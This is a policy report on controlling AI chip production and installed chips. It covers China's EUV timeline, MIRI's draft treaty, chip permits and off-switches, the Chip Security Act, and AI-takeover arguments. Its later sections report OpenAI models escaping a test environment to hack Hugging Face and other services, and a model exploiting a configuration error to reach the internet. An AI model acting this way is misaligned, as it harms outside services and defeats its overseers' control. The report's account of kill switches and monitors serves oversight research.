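ASML had machines that could be called "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if China's first commercial EUV machine came ten years later. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports UBS's view that China will have immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years, several years before AI Futures Project's date. But that date is for a machine good enough to make 7-nanometer chips at scale, which is harder to build than a machine for older chips.

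AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It judges the Shenzhen prototype to be about as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC first used EUV to make 5-nanometer chips commercially in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's chips. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort, in either 2015 or 2021, gives a second estimate of 2038 to 2044.

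ASML is only one example, and China could get there faster. Its engineers know that tin works better than xenon, which ASML tried first, and they can hire people who built the original machines. The state pays for work that ASML's suppliers had to justify commercially. But Chinese fabs have been reluctant to use domestic machines, and toolmakers need fabs to use their machines so they can find faults. An independent supply chain also requires much more than the machine, including photoresist. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for older DUV processes and have barely begun work on EUV photoresist.

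The early dates are believable for a first chip, though the government's 2028 looks optimistic. The late 2030s are a better guess for EUV production at a scale that matters for AI, if engineers develop the machines about as fast as before.

### How much AI could speed this up

AI could speed up this work. An EUV machine relies on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. AI Futures Project also expects better simulations to replace some experiments and automated laboratories to run the rest faster. But engineers would still have to polish mirrors, run light sources for thousands of hours and test machines on real wafers.

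There is no public evidence yet that AI has shortened any part of China's lithography work. The closest evidence comes from Lam Research's etching game, in which an algorithm halved the best engineer's costs, but the game simulated only one step, with a clear target and quick feedback.

Amdahl's formula, which limits the gain from GPUs in mask-making, can also give a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up China's EUV development. Suppose EUV production is ten years away without AI, and AI makes some of the work ten times faster. The ten years would shrink to about eight if that work takes up a fifth of the time, and to five and a half, or around 2032, if it takes up half. Nobody knows the real share, and AI Futures Project calls the effect of AI a large source of uncertainty.

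A halt to general-purpose models would take this help away from Chinese engineers, so ASML's monopoly would probably last longer. If AI keeps improving, governments may have less time than forecast to use ASML's monopoly to restrict AI chips.

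## A draft treaty that would control chip production

The most detailed plan for using the supply chain's monopolies to restrict AI is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, released in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to stop anyone from building AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, because they think such AI could wipe out humanity. The treaty would let chip factories keep running under supervision and halt AI chip production only where inspectors can't track it. But several clauses could stop far more production, some on purpose and some by accident.

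### The main rules

The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto on its governing council. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. The rules for training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many.
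- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10²³.

People could go on using existing models, including chatbots.

The agreement also covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters at declared sites that inspectors can enter. The limit of 16 follows from a short calculation:

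*training time = operations / (chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)*

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, and Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A small secret cluster could therefore cross the lower limit, but most cheats would take too long to reach the upper one.

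Governments would have 120 days to register every covered cluster. This deadline looks optimistic, since Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows up to two years to find clusters of fewer than 100 H100s.

Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the fab, through testing, packaging and server assembly, to a declared data center. They would also monitor production of high-bandwidth memory. Any plant without workable tracking would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body approved its arrangements. If tracking proved impossible in general, Scher and colleagues mention a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative. They prefer supervised production because new chips would still be useful for running permitted AI.

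The draft also restricts some research. It covers better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips and advances in making them.

### Watching the factories

Chip factories would be much easier to monitor than the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include tracking chips from production onwards, three include factory inspections, and two include caps on output. The paper concludes that production is one of the tractable parts of verification, because nobody can currently hide a factory able to make leading AI chips.

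Some of the chips already sold may be hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Better records could probably account for much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might still be missing.

These chips are harder to find at smaller sites. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually visible in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

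Inspectors at the factory would have to tell AI chips from others. Scher and colleagues suggest identifying them by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The best places to inspect would be the packaging plants, which join the memory to the processor and mostly do work for AI. But checking for high-bandwidth memory would miss some AI chips, because half of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 use a slower type of memory.

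Supervising a working fab is also harder than confirming that it has closed. Barnett and colleagues, who belong to the same MIRI team, rate the technology for verifying a shutdown as ready, but rate inspections of operating fabs one step lower, as needing significant work. The MIRI agreement therefore relies on the harder method to keep the benefits of new chips.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a partial precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh or scan the trucks that left, but could not enter the plants. Inspectors can recognize a missile by its size, but a box of accelerators may look like any other box of electronics, so chip inspectors would need access to the production lines.

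### Stricter proposals

Two other proposals from 2026 would stop production outright. In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) calls for a halt to making and selling accelerators for training clusters in data centers. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chipmakers.

AI models that anyone can download trail the best private models by somewhere between three and 15 months, and researchers have removed the safety training from one of them in under an hour for less than $2.50. Knaan Harpaz concludes from this that safety work at the leading companies gains only a little time, and that governments can control factories but not software.

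However, a chipmaker can't know whether a chip will train models or run them, since most accelerators can do both. So the ban would have to cover nearly all large accelerators, or governments would have to track each chip to its data center, as in the MIRI plan. Controls on EUV machines would also not stop China's SMIC, which makes accelerators without such machines.

The AI researcher David Krueger would go further. He would dismantle the supply chain and get rid of the chips already in data centers. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in stray chips. They might also keep track of specialists to stop anyone from rebuilding the industry in secret. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. But phones and laptops use far more of the leading fabs' output than AI does, so their makers would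 have to redesign their chips for older fabs, which might not have enough capacity.

| Proposal | New AI chips | Installed AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Supervised production, possibly with a cap | Registration and monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Barnett and colleagues | No production | No controls required, though they would help |
| Knaan Harpaz | No production for training clusters | No controls |
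| Krueger | No production, factories dismantled | Removal |

### How long installed chips would last

A production stop leaves existing chips running until they wear out or their owners retire them. A simple model shows how long this takes. Suppose computing capacity doubled every *d* months before the stop and every chip lasts *L* months. After *t* months, the chips that were already *L − t* months old on the day of the stop have gone. Total capacity was smaller back then by one halving for every *d* months, so:

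*share retired = 2^(−(L − t)/d)*

If capacity doubled every 10 months and chips last five years, only about 8% of capacity would be retired within two years of the stop. The retired chips would be those installed at least 36 months before the stop, when capacity would have been about a twelfth of its final level.

Capacity has probably grown faster than that. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast of tenfold growth in two years, or a doubling about every seven months. Chip lifetimes are less certain. Scher and colleagues put them at "typically only a few years", which could mean three or five.

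| Chip lifetime | Retired after two years, if capacity doubled every 10 months | Retired after two years, if it doubled every 7 months | Time until half the capacity is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 44% | 30% | 26 to 29 months |
| 4 years | 19% | 9% | 38 to 41 months |
| 5 years | 8% | 3% | 50 to 53 months |

These shares are too high by at most about five percentage points, because the formula also counts old chips that were already out of use before the stop.

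Faster growth before the stop makes the stop slower to take effect, because more of the chips are new. Half the capacity is still left *d* months before the last chips retire, so most of the decline comes at the end.

Real chips would fail at different ages, and a stop would probably make them last longer. Data centers often replace working accelerators because new ones do more with the same electricity. Without new ones, owners would have a reason to keep old chips until they broke, and to repair them with parts from others. The MIRI agreement would restrict such repairs, since it bans reusing parts from discarded chips without permission.

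The installed chips can also do a lot of training in the meantime. By the MIRI formula, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. It could complete a run a thousand times larger in about four months. A moratorium that ignores existing clusters therefore prevents only training runs too large for today's hardware.

Better methods would also make the old chips more useful. One widely cited estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, existing chips could achieve nine times as much after two years. If hardware would otherwise have grown tenfold in that time, a production stop would reduce the total gain from about ninetyfold to about ninefold. Progress in methods might slow, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but chips wearing out would not by itself offset that progress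 for years.

The same trend would undermine the limit of 16 H100s. At a threefold gain per year, one H100 could do the work that 16 do today after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware mainly for this reason. Knaan Harpaz concedes that efficiency gains could defeat a production ban.

### Could the treaty stop chipmaking by accident?

The draft treaty would cover TSMC's mask-making cluster. Making masks for a large fab takes an estimated 3,000 to 12,000 GPUs, roughly 190 to 750 times the treaty's limit for an unregistered cluster. TSMC would have to declare the site and list every chip, by serial number where it has one. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would continuously check what the GPUs were doing.

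The draft would not require TSMC to close the cluster. Most of the cluster's work is physics, and the draft permits AI research for specific industrial uses, which should include the neural network that helps with masks. Training that network could need approval, though, because 3,000 GPUs running at once would pass 10²² operations in about an hour and the absolute limit of 10²⁴ in about four days. The draft lets the technical body grant exceptions for safe uses, and mask-making would be a strong candidate.

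The greater risk is a clause that requires owners to switch off a cluster if the technical body decides it can't verify what the cluster is doing. Scher and colleagues expect verification to require either on-site inspectors or a shutdown until better technology exists. If there were too few inspectors in the first months, they might go first to the largest AI data centers, leaving TSMC's cluster switched off. TSMC would then depend on its old CPU method and on still having enough CPU servers to run it.

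Mask-making should be easier to verify than most work, however. GPUs training a large model exchange data constantly. Mask software can work on separate pieces of a chip, so it probably needs much less traffic between GPUs. The draft allows inspectors to restrict the connections between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical while leaving mask calculations mostly unaffected. TSMC could demonstrate before the agreement took effect that its mask calculations still work under these restrictions.

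The production rules themselves could cause a wider stop. Read literally, they bar a fab from making AI chips until the technical body has accepted the fab's tracking system. No fab would have an accepted system on the first day, so AI chip production would pause everywhere unless the final text included a transition period. Fabs could keep making phone chips on the same lines.

The draft treaty would let members sell each other AI chips fairly freely, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. ASML would need that consent to ship a lithography machine to Intel or Samsung. The draft leaves the exact list of equipment to an annex. If the annex included spare parts, a dispute between the two governments could stop EUV machines in working fabs, and so halt production of phone and laptop chips.

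Taiwan's status makes this problem worse. China does not recognize it as a state, so it might not be able to join as an ordinary member, and under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. Without a similar arrangement, a treaty meant to keep TSMC under supervision could cut the company off from its suppliers.

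### Limits that would be deliberate

The governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues say the cap should allow for replacing old chips and a modest expansion. This could be close to a ban in the first year, because only the oldest chips would need replacing, and fabs made few of those compared with today's output.

If chips last five years and capacity had doubled every seven months, replacements would take 1% of the previous year's output, measured in computing power. With a three-year life and a doubling time of 10 months, they would take 19%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 1% to 19% of that is 230,000 to 4.4 million. How much of its current sales the industry could keep beyond replacements would depend on how the council defined "modest".

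The draft's research rules would affect chip designers more than any loss of their AI tools would. OpenAI's engineers could keep using existing models, but the draft restricts the work they want those models for, which is designing faster or more efficient AI chips. The same rule would apply to Google's next TPU whether AlphaChip or a person drew the layout. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which only to monitor.

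Chipmakers would face a similar problem with new manufacturing processes. Phones and accelerators use the same leading processes, so restricting advances in making AI chips could also hold back the next generation of phone chips. Scher and colleagues accept some loss of progress in exchange for easier verification. More efficient chips would need less electricity and make a secret data center harder to find.

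### How governments could lose the option

MIRI's case for acting soon is that a treaty like this may become impossible later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 developments that could take the option away and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in training methods; new approaches that need less computing; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the public release of such a model; the release of models that can survive on their own |
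| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the paper gives no measurements or dates for most of them. Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and takes this as a reason to act early. The ratings are still useful for deciding what to protect first, because a government can quickly reverse its refusal of inspections but can't make researchers forget a better training method.

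Barnett thinks wider chip production is less of a threat today than the chips already sold, because so few factories can make leading accelerators. If more factories could make them, several other problems would get worse, including distributed training and the failure of research restrictions. It could also lead directly to someone training a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. Barnett therefore wants governments to export chipmaking equipment only to countries that would probably accept inspections later.

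Export restrictions keep the supply chain concentrated for now, but they may also help create a second one that nobody supervises. The 2025 cut-off of design software gave Chinese companies another reason to test local tools, and the ban on EUV sales led China to build its own prototype. Barnett's policy works best if China joins an agreement before its substitutes are good enough. Most forecasts for EUV machines put that a decade or more away. China's older machines could matter sooner if better methods made weaker chips sufficient for dangerous AI.

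Dependence on AI makes a halt harder politically as well as technically, because a halt becomes more disruptive and less popular as companies, armies and households rely more on AI. Investors in data centers also count on continued progress. Barnett proposes restricting training but letting people keep using existing models, which would also spare chipmakers the sudden loss of their design agents.

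This answer stops working once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous just to run. The developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy, since even the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte. So inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing, even on quite small clusters. Barnett includes AI research among the tasks they might have to detect. Inspectors would probably also look into an agent that was designing a better accelerator, so chip designers could lose the tools that the original treaty let them keep.

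Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is now the treaty's most outdated premise.

### Countries that stay out

Critics object that a country outside the agreement could carry on. MIRI's response is a set of rewards and punishments. Members would share access to supervised computing, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and equipment, and their AI services could face import bans. The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

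MIRI correctly adds that chips outside the coalition would wear out, but this would happen slowly. By the calculation above, an outsider would still have half its capacity two to four years after its supplies stopped, and better methods could more than make up for the loss. The treaty therefore needs nearly every country with a large stock of chips to join at the start, as MIRI recognizes. Countries with few chips matter less, because members would monitor the computing that outsiders rent from them.

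China matters most to such a treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Cutting off China's imports would not be enough, because a treaty has to limit the absolute number of chips. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is tiny beside Nvidia's, but it is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Linked together, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit, in about two weeks.

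Knaan Harpaz thinks China has good reasons to join. It already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, its leaders dislike anything that could escape their control, and because it is behind in chips, it might welcome a freeze that stops the gap from growing. But the MIRI draft would also restrict China's work on better chip manufacturing, which would keep it behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Chinese leaders may find that hard to accept after spending so much to end their dependence on ASML. The American government would have to make a similar sacrifice by giving up its lead in AI.

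### Cost and inspections

Knaan Harpaz expects a production halt to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. According to the essay, AI investment supplied 20 to 40% of US economic growth in 2025, and the seven largest technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. Harpaz concludes that governments should halt production now because the cost of doing so grows every year. That cost is also why governments are reluctant.

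Scher and colleagues try to limit the losses from a halt by keeping existing services and some chip production. This would protect AI users better than investors. Data center companies would keep their customers but lose the growth that justified much of their spending. Nvidia and TSMC would lose most of their AI sales under a tight cap.

Governments may also refuse to let rivals inspect military data centers. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. For sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows less intrusive methods, such as automated monitoring with less access for foreign inspectors.

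The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. Members can demand an inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country, but only if the whole governing council agrees, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a majority of a 15-country council decide. The newer version may be easier for the two governments to sign, but each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating.

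## Switching off chips already installed

If governments stopped or supervised the factories, they would still have to deal with the chips already in data centers. The simplest way to halt those chips is for the company running them to stop its work. OpenAI did this twice in 2026 without changing any hardware.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

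OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Engineers who used OpenAI's public models to design chips would probably have noticed nothing.

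The second pause was broader. On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the pause OpenAI had its own agents attack the few services that still had some internet access, and that they found weaknesses in almost every one.

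OpenAI now treats pauses as an ordinary part of development. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company pauses internal training or holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to restart, and its pauses didn't bind other companies.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced a system that makes such a halt faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central way to track and stop the models running in the company's research clusters. It works through permissions:

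1. A researcher starts a job. The job's program registers with Control Room and receives an ID linked to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe.
2. Whenever the program wants output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the engine produces nothing more for that job.

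After a stop, the job's own program can keep running, but it gets no more output from the model (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models*, 2026). The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions so that they don't have to check permission for every request. OpenAI is trying to cut the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers keep changing their own programs, while the engines are few and uniform.

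Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than stopping it. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job, for a total of up to an hour. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the monitor, which is an AI model, can now order the stop directly.

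Control Room can stop reinforcement learning because the model has to produce output to practice. But models also go through an earlier stage of training, in which they learn from existing text and produce no output. Refusing output would not obviously stop that stage, so engineers might have to shut down the training job.

The system also depends on OpenAI's software and on OpenAI wanting to use it. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, said at a conference in Santa Clara that safety software assumes people can switch off the hardware. He wanted real-time off-switches built into AI clusters to make sure they can (TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*).

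### Chips that need a permit

A government that doesn't trust the operator could put a similar check in the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this check, called offline licensing, among its proposed controls for a worldwide pause on large training runs. The chip needs no internet connection because staff can load the permits by hand.

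In a typical design, an authority digitally signs a permit that identifies one chip by its unique ID and allows it a set number of operations. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to a counter and counts down as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows drastically until the next permit arrives.

Take a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about what an H100 achieves in training. A 30-day permit would have to allow:

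*10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds × 30 days ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations*

A training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, would use up about 390 such permits. A chip that was busy only half the time would take 60 days to use up one permit, so the authority would also need to put an expiry date on permits to be sure every chip stopped by a certain day.

With permits, the chip stops unless somebody acts to keep it going. To halt a data center, the authority simply stops sending permits. It doesn't have to reach the chip or persuade the owner. How fast this works depends on how long the permits last:

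| Permit lasts | Operations allowed | Permits needed per second for 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, as in Control Room | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | About 580,000 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | About 230 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²¹ | About 8 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10²² | Less than 1 |

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If permits lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly, half the chips would stop within 15 days of the authority sending its last permit. If permits lasted one day, all the chips would stop within a day, but a technical fault at the authority could then shut down the world's AI services overnight.

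The authority could also reduce allowances later, without touching the hardware, as better methods let developers train the same model with less computing. But a permit covers a number of operations, whatever they are for. The chip can't distinguish training from running a chatbot, so withholding permits would stop both. To stop only large training runs, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest letting chips connect only in small, fixed groups, which could still run models.

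Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that controls that require hardware changes are the least ready part of their plan. A skilled and well-funded owner might also tamper with any of these mechanisms, so inspectors would still have to check the chips.

Supporters of international agreements generally rely more on inspectors than on technical controls. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include off-switches and three include offline licensing.

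### Location checks

Governments have shown more interest in finding out where chips are than in switching them off. One kind of location check times a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2*

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometers from that server. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have been busy.

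A location check only shows where a chip is. The chip keeps working, and an official has to decide what to do about it. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, or who is using it, since customers can rent chips from another country. An off-switch stops the chip itself, and one that works through permits could do so without anybody knowing where the chip is.

### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to require such checks is the US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, the same month the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China.

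*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department one year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using techniques feasible when the law is enacted.

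This leaves the department a wide choice, since the mechanism can be software, firmware (the software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Regular on-site audits would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says companies' own statements might count too, and lists signals from the chip as the toughest option. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a year is too long and that audits should come without warning, as nuclear inspections do.

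Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of smuggling, and the department would study further safeguards. These provisions don't require any chip to stop working. They also don't cover chips that stay in the United States, and the duty seems to begin only when a chip is exported or changes hands. An accelerator already in a foreign data center would apparently be exempt if it stays there.

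By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Support had grown in November, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping restricted chips reach China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to vote on the package. If it passes in December, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to impose the requirement.

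The same package includes the MATCH Act, which would originally have ended ASML's servicing of machines in China. Negotiators have softened it, so ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines.

### Nvidia and the Chinese government

China reacted to the idea of tracking chips long before it became law. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. In the following weeks, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

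Nvidia answered within a week. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's GPUs have no off-switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a switch beyond the owner's control would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to listen in. Researchers soon found weaknesses in it. He had no objection to monitoring software that customers choose to install.

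Ho's wish for an off-switch doesn't necessarily contradict this, because he wanted one that OpenAI could use on its own clusters, while Reber objected to a switch that someone else controls.

Nvidia's position on location checks has changed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

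Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software supports Foster's claim. On November 30, Nvidia announced that non-American neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) would have to install it. The software can show American officials which GPUs a company has and where they are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the server reads data from the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest GPU generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The program only reads data, so it can't shut anything down.

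Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5% of the world's AI chips. It hasn't announced when the rule takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't named any penalties. Nvidia will also inspect chips in person after delivery. In its public statements, the company still rejects off-switches, but a tool that was once optional is now compulsory for some customers.

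### Who would hold the switch?

Reber's security argument is strongest against a switch that works by remote command. Anyone who gained control of it could stop the chips that hospitals and banks rely on at once. Permits reduce this danger because each chip can keep running on its remaining allowance. With 30-day permits, an attacker would have to keep the authority disabled for weeks before most chips stopped, giving it time to recover.

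Permits don't solve the political problem that the authority issuing them might abuse them. The Chinese regulator's suspicion in 2025 arose over a bill about tracking, and a permit that Chinese companies had to renew every month in Washington would be far harder to accept. The US government used chip-design software as leverage in a trade dispute that year, and it would be tempted to use permits the same way. ASML can reportedly disable its lithography machines in Taiwan remotely, so chipmakers may already accept a foreign off-switch, but they have no other supplier of EUV machines, whereas buyers of accelerators in China could turn to Huawei.

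A joint authority might help, because if each permit needed both an American and a Chinese signature, neither government could keep its own chips running against the other's wishes. That would suit a treaty like MIRI's, which already gives each government a veto, but it would also let either one shut down the other's AI industry. China would have to put the same check in Huawei's chips.

### The chips without a switch

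Even if governments agreed, they would have to deal with more than 20 million chips already sold without such a switch. Some might get one later through a firmware update. James Petrie, whose 2024 licensing design Koopmanschap and Barten cite, proposed this and thought the H100 might already have the security features needed. But owners would have to install the update, so governments would need their cooperation or inspectors on site.

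Otherwise, the switch would have to be built into new chips. Going from specification to working rack takes at least a year and a half, so a chip designed from now on to require permits would reach data centers in mid-2028 at the earliest. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven to 10 months, the world will by then have 3.5 to six times as much as it has today, none of it with a switch.

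The old chips' share would then shrink quickly:

*share of capacity without a switch = 2^(−t/d)*

Here *t* is the number of months since permits became standard and *d* is the doubling time in months. After two years, the old chips' share would be 9 to 19%, even if all of them were still in use. But they would still do as much computing as before until they wore out.

The calculation also depends on continued production. If governments halted chip production before requiring a switch, there would be no new chips to put it in. A government that wants both measures should therefore introduce permits before it closes the factories. This is awkward for supporters of an immediate production halt, because the stock of chips would grow for several more years while they waited for permits.

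For the old chips, cutting the power is more practical. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown of the site as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut off a whole data center from a single point. This works on any chip, but the government has to know where the data center is. Epoch AI has located about 15% of the world's AI chips, or some three million, though it looked only for large data centers. Governments could find many more through sales records and inspections.

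### Permits for chip factories

The GPUs that TSMC uses to calculate masks would need permits too, unless the authority exempted them. TSMC's cluster would need a few thousand permits every 30 days, a tiny share of the total. But the same permits would also allow training runs beyond the MIRI limit, so the authority would want evidence that the chips were calculating masks.

Permits also make an exemption less reliable for a fab. An exempt company can carry on as before under an ordinary ban, but with permits it has to keep receiving new ones. A late delivery or a dispute between governments could stop its GPUs even if nobody meant to stop chipmaking, and TSMC would then have to fall back on its older methods.

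The authority could give fabs permits that last 90 days or longer, so that they have a reserve. Withholding permits could then take three months to stop the fabs' GPUs. That delay seems acceptable for a few thousand chips at a declared site with inspectors, because the inspectors could have the power cut in an emergency.

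## Could an AI keep itself running without human chipmakers?

Off-switches and factory closures would work because AI runs on chips that people make, in data centers that people power and repair. Some researchers think this dependence protects people even without a treaty, because an AI that wiped out humanity would soon lose its own hardware. Others think a capable AI could keep running on existing chips until it learned to make more.

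### Why killing the chipmakers could be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied that the AI would probably lose as well. The title of its post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, refers to transformative AI, which means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The argument has four premises:

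- Data centers need electricity from a grid that people run, and people make the replacements for its countless breakable parts.
- GPUs last about five to seven years.
- Each step in making new GPUs depends on a few companies, in different parts of the world.
- Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on by working together. Other organizations have found it hard to copy.

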